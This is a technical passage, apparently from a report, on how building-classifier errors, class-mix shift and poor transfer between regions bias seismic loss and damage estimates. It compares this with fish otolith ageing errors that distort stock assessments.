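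Classification errors that balance out in one city also may not do so in another. The table shows results for the original classifier, which correctly identifies 60% of masonry buildings and 95% of concrete ones, in cities with different building mixes.

| True share of masonry | Predicted share | True mean loss ratio | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.100 | 0.110 | +10% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.110 | 0.116 | +5% |
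| 11% | 11% | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0 |
| 40% | 27% | 0.180 | 0.154 | −14% |
| 70% | 44% | 0.240 | 0.187 | −22% |

Suppose the training city is the one with 11% masonry. Of every 10,000 buildings there, about 444 are masonry labelled as concrete and about 444 are concrete labelled as masonry. The developers find that the predicted total matches a census and pass the classifier on to a city with 40% masonry. Its accuracy on each type is unchanged, but the new city has nearly four times as much masonry to mislabel as concrete and less concrete to mislabel as masonry, so the errors no longer cancel. The loss estimate comes out 14% too low purely because of class-mix shift.

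The direction of the bias also depends on the mix. According to *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018), predictions often overstate the size of large groups, as they do here, where 60% concrete becomes 73%. But the size of a very rare class can also be overstated, a problem epidemiologists know from screening for uncommon diseases. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) notes that the bias can be high when few people have the condition, even if the test is good at recognising both the sick and the healthy. A classifier that is right for 95% of masonry and 95% of concrete will label 6.8% of buildings as masonry in a city where only 2% are, which overstates the mean loss by 9%.

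Input shift and meaning shift also disturb the balance, but they do so by changing the confusion matrix. Suppose the training city has the same 40% masonry as the target city, and the classifier finds 90% of it there. Per 10,000 buildings, it misses 400 masonry ones and labels 300 concrete ones as masonry, so its estimate is only 1% too low. In the target city, plaster hides more of the walls and the classifier finds just 60% of the masonry. The bias is again 14%, even though both cities have the same mix of buildings.

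Errors into and out of a class cannot balance if the class was missing from the training data, because the classifier never assigns any building to it. If 1,000 of 10,000 buildings have rammed-earth walls with a loss ratio of 0.50, and the classifier labels them all as masonry with a ratio of 0.30, the estimated mean loss ratio is 0.02 too low. Only an unrelated error in the opposite direction could offset this.

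Errors in a loss estimate can cancel in the total by coincidence. Dabbeek, Crowley and colleagues (2022) studied errors in the location of buildings, not their class, in *Impact of Exposure Spatial Resolution on Seismic Loss Estimates in Regional Portfolios*. They placed all the buildings of each large administrative region at a single point and compared the resulting annual losses with those from a fine grid. The average error over 35 European countries was 27%. Italy's error was small, but only because overestimates in some regions happened to offset underestimates in others. A government that used those results to divide money between regions would have set about the right national budget but given some regions too much and others too little.

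### What high confidence adds

This arithmetic does not use the classifier's confidence, so a wrong label distorts the total as much at low confidence as at high confidence. However, high-confidence errors usually go uninspected.

Suppose engineers in the 10,000-building city inspect every low-confidence label. They find 240 of the 300 concrete buildings mislabeled as masonry, but only 400 of the 1,600 missed masonry buildings, because the classifier was very confident about the other 1,200. The number of wrong labels falls by a third, from 1,900 to 1,260, but the bias falls only from 14% to 13%.

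Inspection can even make a good total worse. In the city with 11% masonry, where 444 errors in each direction cancelled, suppose the engineers correct 400 of the false masonry labels and only 44 of the false concrete ones. The labels are now more accurate, and the loss estimate has gone from correct to 6% too low. (This is no reason to leave known errors in place. It does mean that a review limited to doubtful cases cannot show whether the total is right.)

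An analyst could add up the probabilities instead of counting labels, so that a building with a 30% probability of masonry counts as 0.3 of a masonry building. This works if the probabilities are calibrated in the target city. Of the 7,300 buildings labeled concrete, 1,600 are masonry, so a calibrated classifier would give them an average masonry probability of 22%. The 2,700 labeled masonry would average 89%. The sum is 1,600 + 2,400 = 4,000 masonry buildings, which is the true number.

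Suppose that the classifier is 95% confident in every label. The sum becomes 0.05 × 7,300 + 0.95 × 2,700 = 2,930 masonry buildings, and the mean loss ratio is 0.159. That is still 12% too low, so adding up probabilities has removed only a small part of the bias. It would help just as little with the 140 buildings with a misleading façade in the earlier class-mix example, because 90 of them were masonry but their masonry probabilities add up to only about seven.

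Overconfidence also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. An analyst could draw a class for each building at random from its probabilities, calculate the loss, and repeat this many times to obtain a range. If every label had 95% confidence, 95% of the results would lie between about 0.158 and 0.160, well below the true value of 0.18. The range reflects only the uncertainty in the classifier's probabilities, which is very low for the buildings that cause the bias.

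### How much real loss estimates move

The loss ratios in the example are invented, so the 14% is an illustration. Several teams have tested how much inventories matter in practice by running different descriptions of the same buildings through one loss model.

The Valparaíso study is the most useful of these for building classes. Local structural engineers inspected 604 buildings through a web platform and recorded their attributes. Gómez Zapata and colleagues then sorted the buildings under two schemes. SARA, which was designed for the Andes, has 17 classes for this city, and the American HAZUS scheme has 11.

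Sorting the buildings into classes requires a weight for each attribute, and the researchers tried two sets. Ductility, a structure's ability to deform without breaking, had a weight of 0.25 in one set and 0.10 in the other. The two sets produced different mixes of classes from the same 604 buildings. The researchers explain that the engineers, who were looking at façades, had misjudged ductility in most cases, which led to confusion between reinforced and unreinforced structures, a difficulty that image classifiers also have.

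The team combined each survey result with a prior estimate of the city's mix, which came either from experts or from the assumption that all classes are equally common. They also set three levels of trust in the outcome. This made 12 combinations for each scheme, and they drew 300 possible building mixes from each. They then ran every mix through the simulated magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which is similar to one that struck the city in 1906.

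The results are curves relative to a reference loss, so they show directions and relative spreads but not a range in dollars. The losses varied widely at the lowest level of trust and varied less as the mixes became more alike. Under SARA, however, uncertainty about the shaking kept the spread considerable even when the mix was almost fixed. Adding the survey to the experts' estimate raised the losses under both schemes, more so under HAZUS.

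Under HAZUS, the weights that favoured ductile classes produced the highest losses, although ductile buildings need stronger shaking to reach the same damage. This is probably because the class also determines the replacement cost. In the SARA data, a low unreinforced masonry building costs $52,500 and houses six people, while a low reinforced masonry building costs $360,000 and houses 18. The model distributes buildings according to population, so each resident adds $8,750 of value in the first case and $20,000 in the second. With loss ratios of 0.30 and 0.10, the loss per resident would be $2,625 for unreinforced masonry and $2,000 for reinforced. A threefold difference in vulnerability then becomes a difference of about 30% in loss. In a model of this kind, a misclassified building gets both the wrong vulnerability and the wrong replacement cost, and the two errors may partly cancel or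 add up.

Price and size contribute most to the largest difference that any of these studies found. Huyck, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing uncertainty of general building stock exposure data*, built inventories of Los Angeles County in five ways and found that the loss estimates differed by a factor of about 2.5. An earlier report on the work, *METEOR* (Huyck, Hu and colleagues, 2019), lists the losses that the county has a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-475 chance of exceeding in any year.

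| Basis of the inventory | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-475 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made data from the GEM Foundation | $55 billion | $98 billion |
| Default data from HAZUS | $96 billion | $170 billion |
| HAZUS data adjusted with satellite images | $73 billion | $126 billion |
| Building outlines extracted from images | $115 billion | $199 billion |
| County tax records | $33 billion | $76 billion |

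Most of the factor of 2.5 comes from differences in total floor area and cost per square foot, so it should not be quoted as the effect of misclassifying buildings. The building outlines contain about twice as much floor area as the tax records, which leave out untaxed property. The first two inventories both use HAZUS data, but newer cost figures alone raised the value of the buildings in the second by 60%. The total value of the buildings varied by a factor of about two across the five inventories, and losses largely followed it. Only the tax records clearly broke this pattern, probably because they contain better information on age and height and led to a separate way of assigning vulnerability. Huyck and colleagues could not say which inventory was the most accurate, so the table shows how much the inventories disagree but not how large their errors are.

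A smaller study separates class from value more clearly. Sanderson and Cox (2023), in *Comparison of national and local building inventories for damage and loss modeling*, matched 3,037 buildings in Seaside, Oregon, between a national inventory and local tax records. The two sources agreed on the structure type of 1,920 buildings (63%), all but one of them light wooden houses. They never agreed on the exact type of a concrete building, partly because one listed frames where the other listed walls.

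Despite this, the average damage was similar once Sanderson and Cox combined the buildings into larger areas, though slightly higher with the national inventory. Wooden houses make up most of the town, which limited how much mistakes about the other buildings could change the average. Earthquake losses were still up to 22% lower with the national inventory because its building values were lower.

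The same researchers also calculated damage for every combination of 36 structure types, four levels of seismic design and 100 locations. Type and design level together explained nearly all the variation in earthquake damage. This is compatible with the earlier result because the calculation gave wooden houses and unreinforced brick buildings equal weight, so it measures how much class could matter in a town where every type was equally common.

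Random errors cancel out less in small portfolios. Born, Dumm and Johnson (2023), in *Epistemic uncertainty in catastrophe models*, examined the 34 buildings that made up the California State University campus in Northridge at the time of the 1994 earthquake. They observed how the average annual loss changed when they altered the buildings' recorded locations, heights and construction types, and the catalogue of possible earthquakes. They found that accurate information was critical for some inputs, such as all-steel construction, and that the effect of one wrong input could depend on another. With 34 buildings and the error rates of the masonry example, the random part of the error would have a standard deviation of 0.014, more than half the size of the bias. An insurer of a single campus therefore has to worry about individual labelling errors as well as systematic ones.

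### Why the losses in Guatemala barely changed

Kalakonas and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They took two rather different estimates of the mix of construction materials in Guatemala's homes, both from earlier work that drew on local experts, and ran each through a model that simulated 250,000 years of earthquakes. The differences in estimated losses were negligible.

| Material | First mix | Second mix |
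|---|---|---|
| Wood | 25% | 25% |
| Adobe | 26% | 20% |
| Unreinforced masonry | 10% | 25% |
| Confined masonry | 16% | 25% |
| Reinforced masonry | 16% | 2% |
| Reinforced concrete | 5% | 1% |
| Other | 2% | 5% |

(The second column adds up to 103% in the original.)

The two mixes differ most in unreinforced masonry, whose share is 15 percentage points higher in the second. That alone would increase the losses, but the share of adobe, which is usually weaker still, is six points lower, and the combined share of the three stronger materials at the bottom of the list (leaving aside "other") is nine points lower. Suppose the loss ratios are 0.45 for adobe, 0.30 for unreinforced masonry and 0.10 for wood and the stronger materials. These figures are invented, but the ranking is realistic. The changes add up to −0.027 + 0.045 − 0.009 = 0.009, on a mean loss ratio of about 0.21, so the second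 mix has losses roughly 4% higher. If all 15 points had come from the stronger materials, the increase would have been 14%. It is smaller because much of the apparent disagreement between the experts was about which weak material the buildings were made of.

The difference between loss estimates also depends on the unit in which they are reported. Kalakonas and colleagues divided each loss by the total replacement cost. This removes the effect of differences in total value, which caused most of the differences in Los Angeles. Much of the factor of 2.5 would have disappeared if Huyck and colleagues had reported their losses in the same way.

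Kalakonas and colleagues also compared assumptions about the earthquakes themselves, some of which had a large effect on the losses. Losses from rare events rose by about 60% when they assumed the largest plausible maximum magnitudes, and losses fell by about 20% with the smallest. A difference of a few per cent between building mixes looks negligible beside these changes, although it could still matter to someone setting an insurance premium.

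Finally, both mixes came from people who knew the country, and they agreed that a quarter of the homes were wooden and that adobe was common. A classifier trained in another country doesn't have this local knowledge to limit its errors, and it could label most of the adobe as a much stronger type. The Guatemalan result is good evidence that two informed estimates of a building stock can lead to nearly the same loss, but it gives little reassurance about a classifier used in a new country whose errors all mistake weak types for strong ones.

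### The missing experiment

No study appears to measure the whole chain from a classifier's errors on building classes to bias in the loss estimate. Researchers would have to apply a classifier trained elsewhere to a new city, compare its labels with the true classes there, and run both through the same loss model. The studies above change the inventory directly instead of using such a classifier's labels. *Bias in the Estimation of Seismic Risk for Municipal Building Stocks* (2023) compares losses from detailed and coarse data for 15 municipalities in Slovenia, but it varies only the location and floor area of the buildings. The closest available figures are the portfolio-wide errors of damage models, which appear in the next section.

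Until someone runs that experiment, the size of the bias from using a classifier in a new city has to be calculated. A loss model turns any set of labels into a definite number, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the confusion matrix for the target city.

An analyst can therefore start with the largest acceptable bias and work backwards. If the city in the example can accept an estimate that is 5% too low, the mean loss ratio can be too low by 0.009, which corresponds to 450 errors among the 10,000 buildings that opposite errors don't cancel. If the classifier wrongly labels 300 concrete buildings as masonry, it can miss up to 750 masonry buildings, so it must find at least 81% of them. The classifier in the example finds 60%. To test whether a classifier meets this requirement, the analyst needs buildings from the target city whose true class someone has checked, because neither accuracy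 in the training city nor confidence in the target city is enough to establish it. The analyst can also use the checked buildings to correct the totals.

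## What happened when building classifiers were moved to another region

Developers usually report a building classifier's accuracy only for the city where they trained it. Tests in a second region are much rarer. In those tests, some models lost almost no accuracy, while one graded fewer than one in five buildings correctly.

### Scores from the training city

Aravena Pelizari and colleagues built one of the two Santiago classifiers in the table below. Sun, Abdelsalama and colleagues made the other for *Vision-Language Models for Structural Exposure Modeling from Street-Level Imagery* (2026) by further training a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, on more than 29,000 façade photographs. The Lisbon scores come from *Deep Learning for Building Attribute Classification from Street-View Images* (2026), which compares several networks on 1,600 buildings in the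 parish of Alvalade. Gonzalez, Rueda-Plata and colleagues described the Medellín network in *Automatic detection of building typology using deep learning methods* (2020), and knew of no earlier attempt to identify structural types with such a network.

| City and task | Score | Test buildings from |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, five attributes, with a street photograph | Mean kappa 85% | Santiago |
| Santiago, five attributes, without one | Mean kappa 75% | Santiago |
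| Santiago, structural type, vision-language model | Accuracy 73% | Santiago |
| Lisbon, ten attributes | Accuracy 57% averaged over classes, 81% over buildings | Alvalade |
| Medellín, non-ductile buildings | Precision 93%, recall 95% | Medellín |

Every test building came from the same city as the training examples. None of the scores measures calibration either.

The scores are also hard to compare with one another. Kappa is accuracy adjusted for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

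κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A classifier that is right 90% of the time, where chance would give 40%, has a kappa of 83%.

The gap between the two Lisbon figures matters more to someone planning to use a classifier in another region. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of concrete buildings and 30% of masonry ones. In a city with 95% concrete buildings and 5% masonry, it labels 87% of buildings correctly. In a city where half the buildings are concrete and half are masonry, it labels only 60% correctly, which is the unweighted average of its two class accuracies. The average over classes is therefore the better guide to accuracy in a place with a different mix of buildings, provided that each class still looks the same there.

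The Medellín figures also need careful interpretation because about 83% of the sampled buildings are non-ductile. A rule that called every building non-ductile would have 83% precision and 100% recall. In one validation set, the network mislabelled 95 of the 1,644 non-ductile buildings (6%) and 123 of the 354 ductile ones (35%). These errors nearly cancel, so the predicted number of non-ductile buildings is only 2% too high. In a city where half the buildings are ductile, the same error rates would put 64% of all buildings in the non-ductile class. That would overstate the number of non-ductile buildings by 29%, solely because the mix of buildings is different.

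A risk model also needs several attributes of the same building to be right. GEM's *Deep Learning Speeds Up Building Classification for Seismic Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that another street-photograph network was 88% accurate for the structural system, 78% for the number of storeys and 69% for the construction period. If the errors are independent, all three attributes are right for 47% of the buildings. The true share could be from 35% to 69%, depending on how the errors overlap.

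In Lisbon, the best network sometimes classified the roof covering correctly from photographs that didn't show the roof. The researchers think it used correlations from the training data, and they warn that these may not hold in a new context.

A general-purpose model with no training on local façades would avoid this dependence, but Sun and colleagues found that one such model, InternVL2-8B, performed poorly on structural attributes. InternVL2-8B is small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

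### Earthquake damage in four countries

The most informative transfer test used surveys of damaged buildings instead of photographs. A team of earthquake researchers collected records from Nepal (757,362 buildings, surveyed after the 2015 earthquake), Haiti (353,534, from 2010), Serbia (1,949, from 2010) and Italy (about 104,000, from seven earthquakes). They trained a model on all the records from one country and tested it on all the records from another.

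The model is a set of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It predicts a building's damage grade from the number of storeys, the building's age and the intensity of shaking at its location. The grade is green for no or slight damage, yellow for moderate to heavy damage, and red for very heavy damage or collapse. The model thus replaces both the building classifier and the vulnerability function in an ordinary loss estimate.

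The researchers measured the share of buildings with the right grade and the error in the totals for the whole portfolio:

portfolio error = ⅓ Σ | observed share − predicted share |

The sum runs over the three grades. Where the table gives two figures for a pair of countries, each is for one direction of transfer.

| Training and test buildings | Right grade | Portfolio error |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 46% (Haiti) to 67% (Nepal) | 3.5% to 15% |
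| Italy and Serbia | 69% and 56% | 5% and 8% |
| Italy and Nepal | 16% and 23% | 52% and 40% |

Moving a model between Italy and Serbia hardly changed its accuracy. Models trained and tested within one country graded 57% of Italian and 66% of Serbian buildings correctly, and the moved models did about as well. However, about 70% of the Italian buildings and 84% of the Serbian ones were green, so a rule that graded every building green would have been right more often than the model. The model was better at estimating the totals, since the all-green rule has a portfolio error of 20% in Italy and 11% in Serbia.

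When classifiers were moved between Italy and Nepal, nearly all their errors pushed the grade totals the same way instead of cancelling out. The portfolio error counts each surplus building twice, once in the grade it wrongly joined and once in the grade it left, so multiplying it by 1.5 gives the smallest share of buildings that would have to change grade to correct the totals. In the worse direction, 84% of the buildings had the wrong grade, and 78% would have to change grade to correct the totals. For Italy and Serbia, 31% and 44% of the grades were wrong, but moving only 7% and 12% of the buildings would correct the totals.

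Several differences between the Italian and Nepalese data could explain the failure. One is the mix of grades. In the Nepalese data, 61% of the buildings were red, while most of the Italian buildings were green. This difference is partly an artefact of the surveys, because the Nepalese data contain no undamaged buildings. Their green grade includes only slightly damaged buildings, so a model trained on the Nepalese data has no examples of undamaged ones.

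Class mix is probably not the whole explanation. The team's training method repeats examples of the rarer grades until all three are equally common, which should stop a model from learning that red is frequent in Nepal. Meaning shift probably contributes too. Two-storey houses built ten years before the earthquake have the same description in both countries, but their walls, workmanship and building codes may be very different, and the model has no input that tells the houses apart.

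The researchers then compared the results with national income per person and with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The average portfolio error was 14% when the two countries' incomes per person were within a factor of ten of each other, and 45% for other pairs. It was 13% when their development indices were within about 20% of each other, and 44% for other pairs.

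This rule is sensible as a first screen, but it is weak because four countries make only twelve ordered pairs and a factor of ten in income is a very wide range. Classifiers transferred badly both to and from Haiti for every other country, including Nepal, which is also poor. The researchers suspect that the quality of the Haitian survey was part of the reason, and they accept that income and development cannot fully capture a region's engineering practice.

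A pooled model did better. The team trained it on 60% of the buildings from every country, giving each country equal weight, and the portfolio error on the remaining 40% was 3% overall and 11% for Haiti. Without equal weighting, Nepal dominated the training data, and the error for Haiti was 26%. But the test buildings came from the same earthquakes as the training buildings, so the result supports including local examples, not moving a model to a country it has no data from.

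The study did not measure confidence, though this would have been easy because decision trees of this kind can report a probability for each grade. The Nepalese result is good evidence that a transferred model can severely bias a total, but it doesn't show whether the user could have detected the problem from low confidence.

### Structural types in another town

Few studies have trained a structural-type classifier in one city and tested it in another, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so with street photographs. One reason is a shortage of data. The Lisbon researchers know of no other public collection that pairs photographs with surveyed structural attributes for earthquake risk.

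The most relevant test used Swiss building records. In *Exposure modelling and seismic vulnerability assessment in Switzerland*, Casciato (2021) trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on the towns of Neuchâtel and Yverdon-les-Bains, then applied it to Solothurn and Visp, which have different mixes of building types. A survey of Solothurn and Visp supplied the actual types. Casciato estimated earthquake damage from the surveyed types and again from the predicted ones, and found a negligible difference.

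This is most of the experiment that the loss studies lacked, although it stops at damage grades and does not estimate repair costs. The result is encouraging because the classifier made many errors even in the places where it was trained. *Building typological classification in Switzerland using deep learning methods for seismic assessment* (Casciato, Khodaverdian and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 73% in Neuchâtel, 65% in Yverdon and 70% for a model trained and tested on both. The most frequent confusion was between two kinds of stone masonry, which probably changes the damage less than mistaking masonry for concrete would.

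The conditions were also favourable because all four towns are in one country, and a federal register describes their buildings in the same way, including the construction period, number of storeys and roof type. A 1950s house in Yverdon is probably much like one in Solothurn. The damage comparison may also understate the effect of classification errors, since most buildings of every type stay undamaged in a moderate earthquake, whichever inventory the analyst uses.

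Vallet (2022), in *Seismic vulnerability of existing structures Large scale assessment of Basel city*, applied a forest trained on Neuchâtel, Yverdon, Solothurn and other Swiss towns to the canton of Basel. The results were close enough to those of a visual survey that Vallet recommended trying the method on the whole country. *A transferable remote sensing approach to classify building structural types* reports a similar result from Italy, where a model developed with almost 18,000 building outlines reliably identified structural types in the Val d'Agri area. Building geometry was among the model's most useful inputs.

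### Damage detection after a new disaster

Models that detect damage in satellite images have had many more transfer tests, because they must be applied to a new place after every disaster. Early evaluations often missed the problem. The standard dataset, xBD, covers 19 disasters and about 850,000 buildings. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports that xBD's original split puts images from every test disaster into the training set. Some of the disasters also overlap geographically, so the paper's new split keeps neighbouring events together.

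*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, an open competition. Teams received an ordinary satellite image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. They had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. In the first phase, the hidden test images came from the same 14 disasters as the training data. In the final phase, they came from two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

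The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds, outlines and grades buildings correctly. Every team with a ranked score in both phases did worse on the new disasters. The leader of the first phase fell from 0.513 to 0.069, and the organisers' baseline model fell from 0.184 to 0.021. The best score in the final phase was 0.182. The correlation between the teams' rankings in the two phases was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Choosing the best model on familiar disasters would therefore have been a poor way to find the best one for a new disaster.

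Some of the first-phase lead may reflect tuning to the hidden test set, since teams could submit up to 20 entries a day. But tuning cannot be the main reason scores fell, because the baseline fell just as steeply. Benson and Ecker (2020), in *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, had already found with two earlier models that performance on familiar disasters did not predict performance on new ones.

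The BRIGHT scores combine several tasks, so they do not show how much of the drop comes from wrong damage labels. An older experiment, *RescueNet* (2020), scored building detection and damage grading separately. Its model still found buildings well in a new set of disasters, but its damage grades became much less accurate. Average precision also doesn't measure calibration. It uses confidence values only to rank detections, so halving every value would leave the score unchanged.

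Why does grading transfer so badly? *DeepDamageNet* (2024) offers two explanations: the same level of damage may look different in different disasters, or the model may rely on how common each level was in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, put both into one formula for the images from a disaster:

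P(x) = π P_damaged(x) + (1 − π) P_undamaged(x)

π is the proportion of damaged buildings, and the other two terms describe what damaged and undamaged buildings look like. A change in π is class-mix shift. A change in the other terms can come from input shift or meaning shift. The mix can vary greatly: in the BRIGHT test areas, 65% of the buildings in the wildfire were destroyed, while 55% of those in the hurricane were damaged but still standing.

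Wang and colleagues also tested large models pretrained on satellite data from around the world, which still had difficulty moving between disasters. More varied training examples seem to help somewhat. In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026), models trained on the many disasters of xBD generally did better on unfamiliar data than models trained only on floods in Pakistan. Their scores still dropped significantly on a hurricane, a flood in Pakistan and an earthquake in Turkey.

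### A model that transferred from simulated buildings

In *Classification of structural building damage grades from multi-temporal photogrammetric point clouds*, Zahs, Anders and colleagues (2023) trained a damage classifier entirely on simulated buildings. They made 448 digital models of houses and apartment blocks, a quarter of them undamaged and the rest with one of three grades of damage, from large holes to total collapse. An earthquake engineer checked that the damage was realistic. They then used software to simulate how a laser scanner on a drone would record each building, as a cloud of points in space, before and after the earthquake.

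The researchers tested the classifier on 125 real buildings in L'Aquila, Italy, which an earthquake struck in 2009. It graded 106 of them correctly. A second classifier, trained on real buildings from L'Aquila, graded 109 correctly, so local data would have added only three buildings. (The paper's headline accuracies of 92% to 95% treat each grade as a separate yes-or-no question. With all four grades together, 106 out of 125 is 85%.)

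The choice of inputs probably explains much of this success. The classifier compares a building's shape before and after the earthquake, and a missing roof or a collapsed storey indicates severe damage in any city. The training data imitated laser scans, while the L'Aquila data came from photographs. Zahs and colleagues therefore measured one building during its demolition with both a laser scanner and photographs, and kept only the measures of change that differed by no more than 10% between the two methods.

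The task was easier than most because it left out slight and moderate damage, which drone data of this kind can't show, and the test set excluded buildings that the engineer could not grade with confidence. L'Aquila is a single city, and the simulated buildings represent small and medium-sized European towns, so the result may not hold on other continents.

Six of the classifier's 19 errors in this study confused undamaged buildings with heavily damaged ones. The researchers examined such cases and found that part of one building had been hidden from view. In the others, the classifier had given the two grades similarly high probabilities, which could have warned a user to send those buildings to an engineer. No comparable check exists for the transfers that failed.

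### Questions to settle before a move

Users should check that the classes mean the same thing in the new region, because definitions can differ even when the names match. The Medellín classifier separates ductile from non-ductile buildings, and engineers infer ductility partly from the date of construction, since Colombia has required earthquake-resistant design only since 1984. In a country that introduced such rules in 2005, a concrete frame from 1995 could look the same as a Colombian one from that year but belong in the other class. Users should also check how the developers chose their examples. Nepal's green grade had the same name as Italy's but contained no undamaged buildings. If the list omits a type of building that is common in the region, the classifier can't be useful for those buildings until someone adds the class.

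The next step is to check whether the visible cues mean the same thing in the new region. A local engineer can review what each input implies about a building's structure in both places. Cues physically connected to the property being classified, like the collapsed storeys in L'Aquila, are the most likely to transfer. Age, number of storeys and façade style depend on local building habits, so they are safer to use within one country, as in Switzerland, than between Italy and Nepal. If nobody knows which cues the classifier uses, the user should assume that some of them depend on local habits.

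Finally, the user should check whether anyone has tested the classifier on a similar move. Similarity should be judged by construction practice, building codes and how surveyors collected the data; comparable national income is only a rough substitute. A useful test leaves a whole city or disaster out of the training data, because a random split of buildings from one city puts near neighbours in both the training and the test data. Developers with data from several cities can run this test by leaving out each city in turn, and the worst result is as informative as the average. If such a test exists, the user should ask for its full confusion matrix and the classifier's confidence in its wrong labels.

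## The same failure with fish stocks and hospital patients

None of the transfer tests on buildings measured how the errors affect estimated repair costs, and they provide little information about the models' confidence. Research in two other fields fills part of this gap. Fisheries scientists have worked out how consistent errors in the age of fish affect stock estimates, and some medical researchers measure how far a model's predicted probabilities drift when it is used at another hospital.

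### Reading a fish's age from its ear bones

A fish has small chalky bodies in its inner ear, called otoliths or ear bones, which add a ring each year. Specialists count the rings under a microscope to find the fish's age, and they read about a million otoliths a year worldwide. The ages go into a stock assessment, a model that estimates how many fish there are, how fast they die and how many young ones join them. According to NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, its assessment of walleye pollock alone uses almost 15,000 otoliths a year, and managers use the result to set the annual catch limit. A fish's age has the same role in a stock assessment as a building's class has in a loss model.

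Moen, Handegard and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic interpretation of otoliths using deep learning*, trained a neural network to estimate the age of Greenland halibut from photographs of otoliths, and it worked well on images from the same collection. Ordoñez, Eikvil and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Fish Age Determination across Different Otolith Image Labs Using Domain Adaptation*, then tried a network of this kind on another laboratory's images. They trained it on 8,218 Norwegian images, with one class for each age from 1 to 26, and tested it on 3,501 Icelandic images of the same species. The Icelandic fish were 1 to 20 years old, so the network had a class for every age in the test. Their results are averages over five training runs.

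| Training images | Test images | Root mean squared error | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Norway | 2.1 years | 10% |
| Norway | Iceland | 5.1 years | 29% |
| Iceland | Iceland | 1.5 years | 8% |

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the network's age estimate and the human reader's. The coefficient of variation measures the same disagreement relative to the fish's age. For example, the coefficient is 28% if the reader's estimate is 10 years and the network's is 15.

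The last row rules out the possibility that Icelandic otoliths are simply harder to read. The Norwegian network's errors also went in one direction. Ordoñez and colleagues write that it "completely overestimated" the ages. The square of the RMSE is the sum of the squares of this bias and the random scatter. If the scatter was the same in Iceland as in Norway, the network overestimated the ages of the Icelandic fish by about 4.7 years on average.

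The failure would have been hard to predict from the photographs, which look alike at a glance but differ somewhat in background, lighting and magnification. The researchers removed the backgrounds, scaled every otolith to the same height and retrained the network on the processed Norwegian images. The error in Iceland fell to 3.6 years, so these differences were probably part of the cause. Magnification could well explain why the network overestimated age. Earlier work had found that such networks make little use of an otolith's internal structure, and a network that relies on size and outline would judge an enlarged otolith to be older.

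Ordoñez and colleagues did not report the network's confidence in these ages.

Moving a model within one organisation can be much easier. Hutniczak (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) for supplementing Pacific halibut age determination*, describes tests at the International Pacific Halibut Commission, which manages the halibut off Canada and the United States. For each of nine fishing areas, Hutniczak compared a model trained on 2,000 images from the other areas with one trained on 2,000 images from all nine. Leaving an area out often changed the error no more than repeating the training did, but with only three runs of each model, the tests could have missed a small effect. Time mattered more, as a model trained on otolith images from 2019 had a 24% higher RMSE on images from 2024.

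The comparison with Iceland is loose because the species and the models differ, but it suggests that how a laboratory prepares and photographs otoliths can matter more than where the fish lived. Someone moving a building classifier to a new place should therefore check the cameras and the survey procedure as well as the architecture.

### From wrong ages to a wrong view of the stock

A simple way to estimate mortality shows how an age bias gets into the result. In a steady population, the number of fish alive at age a is

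N(a) = N₀ exp(−Z a)

Z is the total mortality rate, the sum of natural and fishing mortality. An analyst plots the logarithm of the number of fish against age and estimates Z from the slope.

Suppose total mortality, Z, is 0.30 a year, half of it from fishing. If a classifier makes every fish 40% too old, so that a 10-year-old is recorded as 14, the same decline in numbers is spread over 40% more years, and the estimate of Z falls to 0.30/1.4, or 0.21. Subtracting natural mortality of 0.15 leaves 0.06 for fishing, less than half the true rate, so the fishery appears to put little pressure on the stock. If the classifier instead makes every fish 20% too young, estimated fishing mortality is 0.225, which is 50% too high.

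If a classifier overestimates every fish's age by exactly five years, the slope doesn't change and the mortality estimate is right, but the analyst places every fish in a birth year five years too early. The damage depends on how the error changes from one age to the next, so knowing that a classifier overestimates age isn't enough to predict it.

Ageing errors distort estimates of recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year, even when the errors are balanced. Human readers of Pacific cod otoliths get the true age only about 61% of the time, according to *A simulation framework for evaluating multi-stage sampling designs in populations*. Suppose 60% of the fish in a sample are given the right age, 20% are aged a year too young and 20% a year too old. If one year produced 1,000 of the sampled fish and the years around it produced 100 each, the strong year will appear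 as 640 fish and each of its neighbours as 280. The tenfold difference shrinks to a factor of 2.3, although the average age is correct. Balanced errors like these would cancel in a city's total loss, but not in an estimate that depends on the differences between classes.

A full assessment estimates all of these quantities together. *Interactions between ageing error and selectivity in statistical catch-at-age models* (Henríquez, Licandeo and colleagues, 2016) tests how ageing error affects such an assessment, using the Patagonian toothfish off southern Chile, which often lives for more than 50 years. Until 2006, readers counted rings on the fish's scales to estimate its age. The outer rings overlap on an old fish's scales, which makes the fish look younger. When readers switched to otoliths, the highest estimated age rose from 23 to over 30.

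An experienced reader aged 392 fish from both their scales and their otoliths. The researchers fitted a curve to the pairs:

expected scale age = y_max (1 − exp(−m × otolith age))

The curve flattens towards y_max, so the older a fish is, the more its scales understate its age. From the curve and the scatter around it, the team built an ageing-error matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded age for every true age. (It is a confusion matrix with ages as the classes.)

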